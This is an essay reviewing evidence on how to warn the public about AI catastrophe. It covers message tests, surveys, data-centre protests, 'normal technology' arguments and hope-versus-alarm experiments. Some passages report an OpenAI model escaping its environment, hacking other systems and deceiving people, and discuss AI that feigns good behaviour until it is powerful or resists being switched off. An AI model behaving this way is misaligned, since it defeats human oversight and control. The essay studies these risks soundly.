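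Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, the other two averaged zero, meaning that people picked them as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might have done better too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a familiar danger, did respectably, which suggests that the size of a catastrophe isn't what puts people off.

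In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but seldom connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a strategy that counts on worried workers to press for laws.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action more directly. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, the group proposed to show people different AI harms, then measure what they intended to do and whether they would sign a petition. In its March 2026 trial, with 3,467 British adults, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but we can't tell from that total whether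 people who had read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

Jobs ranked first in one test and some way down the list in the other. The tests used different measures in different countries, so the difference isn't surprising, but it should make campaigners wary of relying on any one ranking. In both tests, extinction did poorly when it competed with nearer harms.

A message about existential risk can persuade people when it has an hour to itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and those who had known less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. An audience that chooses to attend such an event and starts at 50 percent is hardly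 typical. Still, these people didn't recoil from the subject in the way the argument about death would lead one to expect.

### Who might act

Before the message test, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identified five groups that seemed closest to taking civic action on AI. To find them, the researchers asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements, sorted the respondents by computer into 20 clusters, and kept the clusters whose members worried about AI and tended to be politically active.

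Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of these groups. One, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, has an estimated 20.2 million members across the five countries. They are well educated, use AI a great deal and protest more than most. They are also about twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The other, the World Guardians, has an estimated 31.2 million members. They are richer, slightly older and more progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

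The researchers chose these groups partly because their members were already worried and active, which helps explain why they look easy to mobilise. The message test also didn't show which themes work best on these groups, because it compared respondents by traits such as age and voting record.

The World Guardians also fit the theory poorly. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe, but they worry about what AI might do to future generations and the world. If they are among the people most likely to act, a personal stake can't be essential, and a frank warning might suit them well.

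### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

People who favour starting with nearer harms sometimes also argue that talk of catastrophe has already failed. They say public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, and they attribute this figure to the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries.

That survey can't show such a fall by itself, because the foundation collected its answers in June 2025. The 67 percent would have to come from an earlier poll, and a comparison would mean little unless both polls asked similar people the same question. Trippenbach and colleagues at Seismic cite the 2025 survey and a 2023 British government survey, and conclude instead that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60 percent. A collapse in concern would have helped their argument, so they had good reason to mention one.

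The supposed fall from 67 to 36 percent is not good evidence that frank warnings have backfired, because small differences in wording and counting can easily produce a gap of this size. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 Americans, 85 percent were concerned about losing human oversight. That total includes the 27 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Counting only those who were very or extremely concerned gives 58 percent.

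### What data-centre disputes show

The best evidence for starting with local harms may be what people have already done. By the middle of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need, because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Such opposition blocked or delayed about $130 billion of planned construction in the first three months of the year. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre, and the project did not go ahead. At about the same time, around 300 people attended a PauseAI protest in London, the group's biggest up to then.

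The difference is striking, but signing a petition takes less effort than spending an afternoon marching. It would be fairer to compare the Pennsylvania petition with an online petition about extinction, or PauseAI's march with a march about data centres. Even then, the data centre march might well have drawn more than the 300 people who turned out in London, since some American towns have had to move meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in.

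Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that the difference lies in what people can picture. Mancur Olson's account of collective action suggests it could lie in how much each person gains by acting. Suppose a data centre would take $20,000 off the value of a nearby house, and an hour at a council meeting lowers the chance of approval by 1 in 500. That hour is worth $40 to the owner, twice the value of their time and trouble. An hour spent campaigning against extinction might be worth a cent to them. The homeowner also knows who will make the decision, when they will vote and what would count as winning.

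These advantages come from the kind of decision involved, so a campaigner can't get them just by switching topics. Someone who talks about AI and jobs in general raises a familiar worry but doesn't give listeners a council to petition. *UK Compass*, a British survey of voters, found that the strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done about it. A message about extinction could include all of this too, if there were a bill to support.

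Stopping a data centre may also do little about AI, because the company can build in the next county. If enough counties refuse, the industry might have to slow down, which some people who fear loss of control would welcome. But the residents are trying to protect their town, and many would presumably be satisfied if the company built elsewhere.

### Making a distant risk feel close

If people need to picture a harm before they act, perhaps someone could help them picture a distant one. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The As-If Machine* with an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under a different policy or after a disaster. The system asks about a person's circumstances and writes a personal opening scene. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggests a few words whenever they pause.

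The researchers ran two experiments, neither about AI risk. In one, a study of science funding with 1,007 participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 participants, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, a second group read a story by experts on the same topic, and a third used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

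Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer, by almost the same amount. Compared with reading the experts' story, the gain was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average writer felt closer to the issue than about 64 or 65 percent of readers did. Compared with irrelevant writing, the gains were 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations.

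The effects on policy support were much less even. For satellite security, support rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the readers and 0.67 compared with the irrelevant writers. For science funding, the gains were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. In the science funding experiment, people who knew more about the subject barely changed their policy views.

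It is hard to know which of these topics AI catastrophe resembles. Most people have probably thought little about specific rules for powerful AI systems, as with satellites, but they have seen many films about killer robots. The researchers also asked for opinions straight after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted or led to any action.

Some participants got so caught up in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." If people feel that way about a satellite outage, they could find a story in which AI kills them even harder to believe. A story set in the months before, when a company finds that it can no longer switch off a system it relies on, might work better because the narrator is still alive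 and can act.

### Whether the pressure would reach loss of control

Soares's objection to campaigning about faked videos also applies to campaigns about jobs and electricity bills. Legislators could respond with retraining grants, a cap on power prices and age checks for chatbots, without restricting the most dangerous research. This might even make matters worse, if voters decided that politicians had dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that campaigns could end in symbolic measures that "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity."

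Choosing a message by its appeal can also be a way of avoiding the subject. An expert who is embarrassed to bring up extinction now has a respectable excuse to talk about jobs instead, because jobs do better in message tests. But those tests rank harms by how well audiences respond to hearing about them, which has little to do with how likely or serious the harms are. If every worried expert talks about jobs, the public will reasonably conclude that experts worry most about jobs.

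Trippenbach and colleagues answer the objection about laws by pointing out that different harms call for some of the same regulatory measures. A government that wants to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide might require companies to test models before release, submit to outside audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. It could later apply the same requirements to more dangerous systems.

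British campaigners have had some success of this kind. After 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen a stream of posts about self-harm, died, her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. But the extension covers another harm to users. A law that requires testing helps with loss of control only if the tests cover it, and an inspector looking for harmful advice to teenagers won't necessarily check whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

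California offers only limited evidence that public anger about chatbots leads to laws on catastrophic risk. In 2025 its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. But SB 53 came from Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, who had been working on catastrophic risk since before the chatbot cases became prominent. Pressure over nearer harms may have helped SB 53 pass, but the bill still needed an author who was worried about catastrophe.

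So the approach seems to need at least some people who speak frankly, if only to tell legislators what to put in the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues also go too far when they say that engagement must begin with harms people already find relevant. ControlAI signed up more than 100 British parliamentarians by talking to them about extinction. Lawmakers aren't the general public, but a ranking of 18 messages can't show that no other way to start would work with the public.

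The charge of avoidance is easier to answer, because a speaker can start with jobs and then go on to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms, so a speaker need not choose between the two. The consultancy Engagious tried them in sequence in the summer of 2026, with focus groups of liberal and conservative Americans who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends opening with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing a recent incident, and only then turning to catastrophe and regulation.

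In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The researchers also changed other parts of the script and had no comparison group, so the incident may not fully explain the change. But unlike an electricity bill, the incident is a harm people can picture that is also an example of the danger in question.

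Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, though agreeing with a policy in a focus group requires no sacrifice. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, which relate to loss of control much more directly than retraining grants do. Some of the conservative men worried that China would carry on if America restrained itself, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

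## The case for optimism and against alarm

Campaigners who open with extinction and those who open with jobs both want the public to be more alarmed about AI. Many other people want the public to be less alarmed, for different reasons. Some think the danger is small, or too uncertain to guide policy. Others object that talk of extinction helps AI companies, that it makes people give up, or that hope gets better results. The first group disagrees with Soares about AI itself, but the second could accept everything he believes about the risk and still want him to talk about it differently.

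### Calm as an accurate description

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They don't think they are avoiding a hard truth by taking this position.

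By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find this out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already fixed, so the 2 percent reflected only the astronomers' uncertainty about it, which further measurements resolved. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today will reveal what future leaders will do in a crisis.

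Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give that much power to a system that hadn't proved itself on smaller jobs. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can look inside a model and use other AIs to catch deception, and secure networks can limit the damage if developers miss it.

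The Hugging Face incident counts somewhat against this, because the OpenAI model escaped its closed environment without anyone deciding to give it more access. But the escape was also the kind of early failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to expose a bad system before it does something worse.

They also object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Nobody has either kind of basis for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude, and someone who can choose the estimate can justify almost any conclusion. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. If that chance is 10 percent, the policy is worth $5 trillion,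 or 50 times its cost. If it is 0.01 percent, the policy is worth $5 billion, a twentieth of its cost.

The policies could also do harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would mostly give those companies more power. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help either way, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against hacking. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

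However, uncertainty about the odds doesn't mean they are low, and it supports calm no better than it supports alarm. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is in effect betting that the low ones are right. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to creating a category of "speculative risk" and then giving it low priority. The asteroid seems to merit the opposite treatment, and astronomers did publish the 2 percent figure and keep watching. They also had seven years' warning, whereas the first conclusive evidence about AI risk might be the catastrophe itself.

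Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the conditions on their view more explicit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were starting an organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards such self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by AI agents, but the three researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Someone who hears that AI is normal technology, without the "unless and until", gets more reassurance than Narayanan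 offers.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The writer admits to wanting this too. That wish may well explain why some readers like the essay, but it doesn't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and some people may find doom attractive too. A calm view also doesn't have to lead to inaction. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reported that security experts saw recent AI incidents as a reason for tighter oversight but not for panic.

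### Whether talk of extinction sells AI

In autumn 2026, several writers argued that warnings of extinction help the companies they seem to target. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), the journalist Kat Tenbarge called such warnings a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. Meanwhile, she wrote, other people suffer from AI's pollution, disinformation and fake nude images.

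In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball puts more of the blame on a myth cultivated by technology companies, that brilliant men are creating things the rest of us can't comprehend. He says the companies now seem to believe it themselves. He thinks critics who argue about the probability of extinction have already accepted the industry's framing.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that insiders' warnings are part of the sales pitch for AI, "intentional or not." He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and that investors will pay more for an immensely powerful technology. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He still allows that the risks may be real.

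The charge that the people giving the warnings don't mean them fits badly with what some of them have given up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Tenbarge noted that he had reportedly worked there for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. But TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He was therefore leaving more than a new job. Resigning can also bring fame, so it is decent evidence of sincerity but not proof. It is much weaker evidence that the warning is correct, since people have given up far more for false beliefs.

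Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, kept his job, so he gave up less. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he said Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. This would be a strange way to sell software, because customers may want a very powerful AI, but they presumably don't want one that its makers can't control.

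Serazio's version of the charge still stands, because it concerns the effects of warnings rather than the motives behind them. Even a sincere warning could make investors more excited. Testing this would require knowing whether customers and investors spend more after such warnings, and how much of any increase is due to the warnings rather than the new models that prompted them.

The claim about regulation is also hard to settle. A large company might welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. But AI companies lobbied against SB 1047, even though the bill was mild.

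There is better evidence that talk of enormous power can encourage a race. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) describes President Trump telling the United Nations General Assembly that September, at the height of public alarm about AI, that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A leader who believes that AI could overpower everyone may decide to stop it or to get it before China does. People who warn about superintelligence can't control which conclusion their listeners draw, even if the warnings benefit no company.

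Tenbarge and Sinha also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk stayed just as concerned about immediate harms, which eases this worry somewhat. But newspapers and legislatures can't attend to both as easily as readers can, because front-page space and legislative time are limited.

None of this shows that the warnings are false. A roofer who says a roof leaks probably wants the work, so the owner should get a second opinion, but the roof may still leak.

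### Danger and inevitability

In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, criticises technological determinism, the idea that technology simply arrives and society has to adapt. She says this idea hides the fact that particular people decide what to build and where to use it, and she worries about people who feel they have no choice. Despite its title, the article doesn't discuss extinction.

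In a British survey by the institute she leads, 70 percent of respondents said they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. She replies that the public has numbers and buying power. Writers and artists are suing over copyright, protesters are marching against data centres, and tens of thousands of people have written to their members of Parliament about who gets access to private data.

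Devlin's complaint applies to only some warnings. "AI is dangerous" and "AI is unstoppable" are separate claims, and people who sell AI often make the second without the first, as when they tell workers to get on board or be left behind. An hour of campaigning does the public good only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the outcome is fixed will see the hour as worthless, however terrible the outcome. But if campaigning can lower the chance at all, a greater danger makes the hour more valuable. So it is reasonable to suspect that claims of inevitability discourage people more than claims of danger do.

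In practice, though, a warning that doesn't say what people can do may make them feel helpless, even if it never describes the danger as inevitable. People who hear that AI could kill everyone within a few years may naturally wonder what a letter to Congress could do about it. Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill us all by the end of the decade. But in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't answered the most essential question, which is what people are supposed to do about it.

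What a speaker calls inevitable also matters. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, but they don't think anyone has to build it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable" but says the odds of surviving it are good if people act carefully. His essay is more cheerful than their book but more discouraging to anyone who wants to stop the technology, though the book may be more discouraging to someone who wants to make superintelligence safe.

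Kapoor and colleagues accuse some of the industry's harshest critics of sharing its determinism, because those critics treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to protect society. The charge is partly fair, since such critics do tend to assume that laws and institutions won't restrain a superintelligence once it exists. But they also campaign to slow its development, so they must believe that people can slow it.

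Devlin says that powerlessness is feeding resentment and that more people are taking a stand, so feeling powerless evidently doesn't make everyone passive. Her institute's survey can't show which messages made people feel that way. A researcher could test how different messages affect action by writing four versions of the same article, describing AI as either very or slightly dangerous and its spread as either inevitable or a matter of choice, and comparing how many readers of each version sign a petition.

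### Hope as a way to recruit people

Some people who take AI risk seriously want to spend more time describing what a good future would look like. They say films already depict plenty of disasters, and talented people would rather help build something extraordinary than just prevent something awful. Rival countries might also find it easier to cooperate towards a shared goal than against a shared threat. In the Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Another 42 percent felt both equally, though, so the hopeful case seems to have reached many people already.

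Amodei tried to give people "something inspiring to fight for" in an earlier essay about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end. He thought that both enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to do this.

Describing a wonderful future may lead people to support faster AI development rather than safety. Someone who hears that AI will soon cure cancer has good reason to want it sooner, especially if a relative is ill. To win support for safety, the speaker must also explain that rushing could prevent the cure. Hope also doesn't necessarily convince people that their actions can help. A person can believe that AI might end Alzheimer's disease and still think that writing to a senator is a waste of time.

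Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay*, and it is mostly about the risks. Amodei asks readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he partly means the belief that doom is inevitable. He calls that belief false and self-fulfilling. It could be self-fulfilling because people who think nothing will help have no reason to do the work that might save them. Believing that the chance of doom is 50 percent wouldn't have the same effect, because it gives people a strong reason to do that work.

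Amodei also means a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He says that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024, that they demanded extreme actions without enough evidence, and that this led to a backlash. By 2025, politicians were talking about AI's opportunities instead. The timing fits his account, but it also fits other explanations, including a new American administration, heavy lobbying and the popularity of the products themselves. Amodei also has a personal interest, since the extreme actions would have included stopping companies like his.

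Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and attacking anyone who spoke too plainly. But Amodei does not oppose all alarm. He compares powerful AI to a country of geniuses that a security official might call the most serious threat in a century, and he says he is trying to "jolt people awake."

Some people fear that despair about AI could lead to violence, and there has been one serious case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors allege that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. The target was Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman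 Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reported that the attack started a small fire on the driveway gate but injured nobody.

Prosecutors say the man was carrying a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He had also written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and in July he was still awaiting a preliminary hearing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

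If the document is his, fear of AI was probably part of his motive, but that fear may have come from illness, since a psychotic person may fix on whatever frightening idea is in the news. One case also can't show that franker warnings make violence more common, or that hopeful ones would have prevented this attack. Still, a speaker who says that everyone may soon die and that the authorities won't help should expect a few listeners to draw terrible conclusions. It seems sensible for the speaker to add that violence is wrong, and that killing one executive wouldn't stop a race among several companies and countries.

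### What frankness means at 1, 10 and 90 percent

People who urge experts to tell the public a hard truth assume that it is true. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, someone who announces that AI will probably kill us all is brave but is also misinforming people. Nobody can yet settle who is right, so advice to be frank can only mean that experts should say what they believe, and they disagree widely.

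An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent should say that it probably won't happen. She can add that a 1 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. Soares dislikes this kind of argument when it comes from people who privately think the chance is substantial, but it honestly reflects this expert's view. She might reasonably support testing and incident reports but oppose a long halt, since in 99 cases out of 100 it would delay new medicines without preventing an extinction.

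An expert who sees a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction has to say both that humanity will most likely survive and that AI companies are taking a risk no government would knowingly allow in any other industry. These claims sound contradictory, but leaving out either would mislead people. Hubinger's estimate is in this region, at more than 10 percent within a decade.

Someone who puts the chance that AI will kill us at 90 percent misleads people by talking about "challenges" or "potential pitfalls". But she should explain what the 90 percent depends on. If she means that we will probably die unless governments stop the AI race, and that the chance would fall to 20 percent if they did, she has a very strong reason to campaign. If she thinks it is 90 percent whatever anyone does, she may still say so when asked, but she has no policy to recommend.

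The public also needs to hear from all the experts. Suppose eight of ten experts put the risk at 1 percent, one puts it at 10 percent and one at 90 percent. Their average is 10.8 percent. If only the two most worried speak up, the public hears an average of 50 percent, and if only the other eight do, it hears 1 percent. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks something like the first case happened that September, when some of the most extreme views of the risk reached a mass audience because "fear sells". So experts who think the danger is small would have to be as frank as Soares wants worried experts to be.

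## Whether reassurance lowers the demand for action

Hardly anyone has tested whether reassuring people about AI catastrophe makes them less willing to act than people who are told nothing. The closest experiments are about AI's electricity use, AI in general, and climate change, and most measure survey answers rather than actions.

### Good news about AI and energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read a paragraph of good news: AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. Two groups read bad news: putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one version credited scientists and the other the news media.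 The fifth group read nothing.

Everyone then answered questions on a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers meant a better effect or more support.

| Question | Average with no message | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
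| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |

According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. If good news had no effect, a drop of 4.2 points or more would turn up about 7 percent of the time. The evidence that bad news raised support is somewhat stronger, since the same test gives just under 3 percent. The gap of almost 10 points between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. So people who read good news wanted less regulation than people who read bad news, but perhaps not less than people who read nothing.

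If a scientist who is worried about AI reassures the public instead of warning it, the public may well demand less action, if only because it never hears the warning. Reassurance from a company may not change much if people would otherwise have heard nothing.

Beliefs also changed about five times as much as support for regulation. Even after the good news, average support for stricter rules was about 37, well above neutral. People can think AI is good for the environment and still want data centres to obey environmental rules. It would be harder to believe that AI can't escape human control and still want a law to prevent it. Reassurance about catastrophe might therefore reduce support for the relevant laws more than this experiment suggests, provided people believed it.

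People might not believe reassurance from AI executives, whom most Americans distrust. Brodeur and colleagues found that crediting scientists or the news media made almost no difference, but they didn't test crediting an AI executive. They also asked their questions right after the reading and didn't ask anyone to sign or write anything. Their two texts covered different subjects, with the good news about buildings and the bad news mostly about chatbots. That may explain why the good news raised support for subsidies so much, since the subsidies were for the kind of technology readers had just seen praised.

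Bad news about electricity made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, but good news didn't make them noticeably more optimistic. Reassurance about one harm may do little to calm people about another. Good news about buildings did make people more willing to pay for a chatbot, though, so it may have helped AI's image in some ways.

### Good and bad news about AI in general

In May 2024, researchers tested longer messages in a survey of 3,165 Americans. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a similar article about what could go wrong in the same areas, and a third read only a short definition of AI.

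On a seven-point scale, the cheerful article raised people's expectations of AI by 0.40 and the gloomy one lowered them by 0.80. The gloomy article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the cheerful one did not significantly lower it. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the third group had no article to read. The people who remained in the first two groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested than those in the third, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

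In 2021, James Bingaman and colleagues tested a message that, unlike the previous two, was mainly about extinction. It was a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." Of the people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 59 percent of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems and 58 percent of those who read neither sentence. These differences are small, though a single sentence is a weak test.

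In both of the larger experiments, bad news raised support for regulation more clearly than good news lowered it. This may be because people have already heard plenty of good news about AI from the companies selling it, so another paragraph of it has little effect.

### Good news about carbon emissions

Better evidence that reassurance weakens motivation comes from research on climate change. In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress on emissions. The optimistic message stressed that emissions had stopped growing, and the pessimistic one stressed that they had again not fallen. Because both were true, the experiment comes close to testing the effect of tone alone.

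People who read the optimistic version saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, were less distressed by it, and were less motivated to act than those who read the pessimistic version. The good news didn't make them feel more able to help, contrary to what people who favour hopeful messages had predicted. In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that motivation was strongly related to negative emotions and only weakly to hope.

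The researchers concluded that good news lowers perceived risk, which lowers distress, which weakens motivation. This is plausible, but they randomly assigned only the messages. Lower motivation may have led people to report less distress, or something else about the message may have affected both. As in the experiment on AI and energy, the clear difference was between good news and bad news.

In *Good news about good news*, Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024) also suspected that Hornsey and Fielding's participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. They had been asked how the message affected them, and someone who has just read a gloomy paragraph about the climate can guess the expected answer.

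Chiancone and colleagues disguised good news about climate change as the answers to a quiz. They asked 2,001 Americans ten factual questions, then told some of them the correct answers to up to three. One answer was that solar and wind power employed four times as many Americans as coal, a figure 96 percent of participants had underestimated. Learning these facts had no detectable effect on how worried people were, whether they would pay higher taxes or support stronger policies, or how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a climate group.

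This experiment was larger and hid its purpose better, and the donation involved real money. But the good news also didn't make people more confident that the world would halve its emissions by 2050. Because it hardly reassured anyone, we can't learn from the experiment what happens when reassurance works. The participants also included three times as many Democrats as Republicans, and many participants may have had settled views about the climate.

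### Why good news could work either way

Chiancone and colleagues use a simple model, similar to Mancur Olson's reasoning about collective action, to explain why good news might encourage or discourage people. Someone who cares only about the result should contribute when δ*B* > *c*, where *B* is what success is worth to her, δ (delta) is how much her contribution raises the chance of success, and *c* is what she gives up by contributing.

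Suppose a council will discuss a petition only if it has 100 signatures by midnight. If it has 10 or 300 at five to midnight, one more makes no difference, so δ is 0. If it has 99, one more decides the matter and δ is 1. Good news about progress can therefore motivate people who thought a cause was hopeless and make people who thought the result would be close less likely to act.

News that the danger is small affects *B* instead. If the petition is about a chemical leak that turns out to be harmless, success is worth less to her, so she has less reason to sign no matter how many others have signed. The argument that reassurance weakens action is therefore much stronger for the message "the danger is small" than for "we are making progress."

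Surveys of hope fit this distinction. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement. Engagement included private habits and support for policies as well as activism. People tended to be less engaged if their hope rested on the idea that climate change wasn't much of a problem (a correlation of −0.40), and more engaged if they felt hopeful about actions they could take (0.40). Both correlations are substantial, since 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

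But someone who never cared about the climate may justify doing nothing by saying climate change isn't a problem, in which case the hope isn't causing the inaction. Experiments can avoid this difficulty. In those that Geiger and colleagues reviewed, hopeful messages raised engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations on average, enough to put the typical recipient ahead of about 53 percent of people who received none. These messages mostly said that society or the individual could do something, or that the problem was important. None of the review's categories consisted of messages saying the problem was minor, so we can learn little from the average about reassurance of that kind.

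*Learning about successfully implemented sustainability policies abroad* (Mackin, Spelman and Waytz, 2024) reports four studies in which Americans became more supportive of environmental policies at home after learning that similar ones had worked in other countries. This was good news about a remedy, which people could believe without becoming any less worried, so the finding is weaker evidence for optimism than it first seems.

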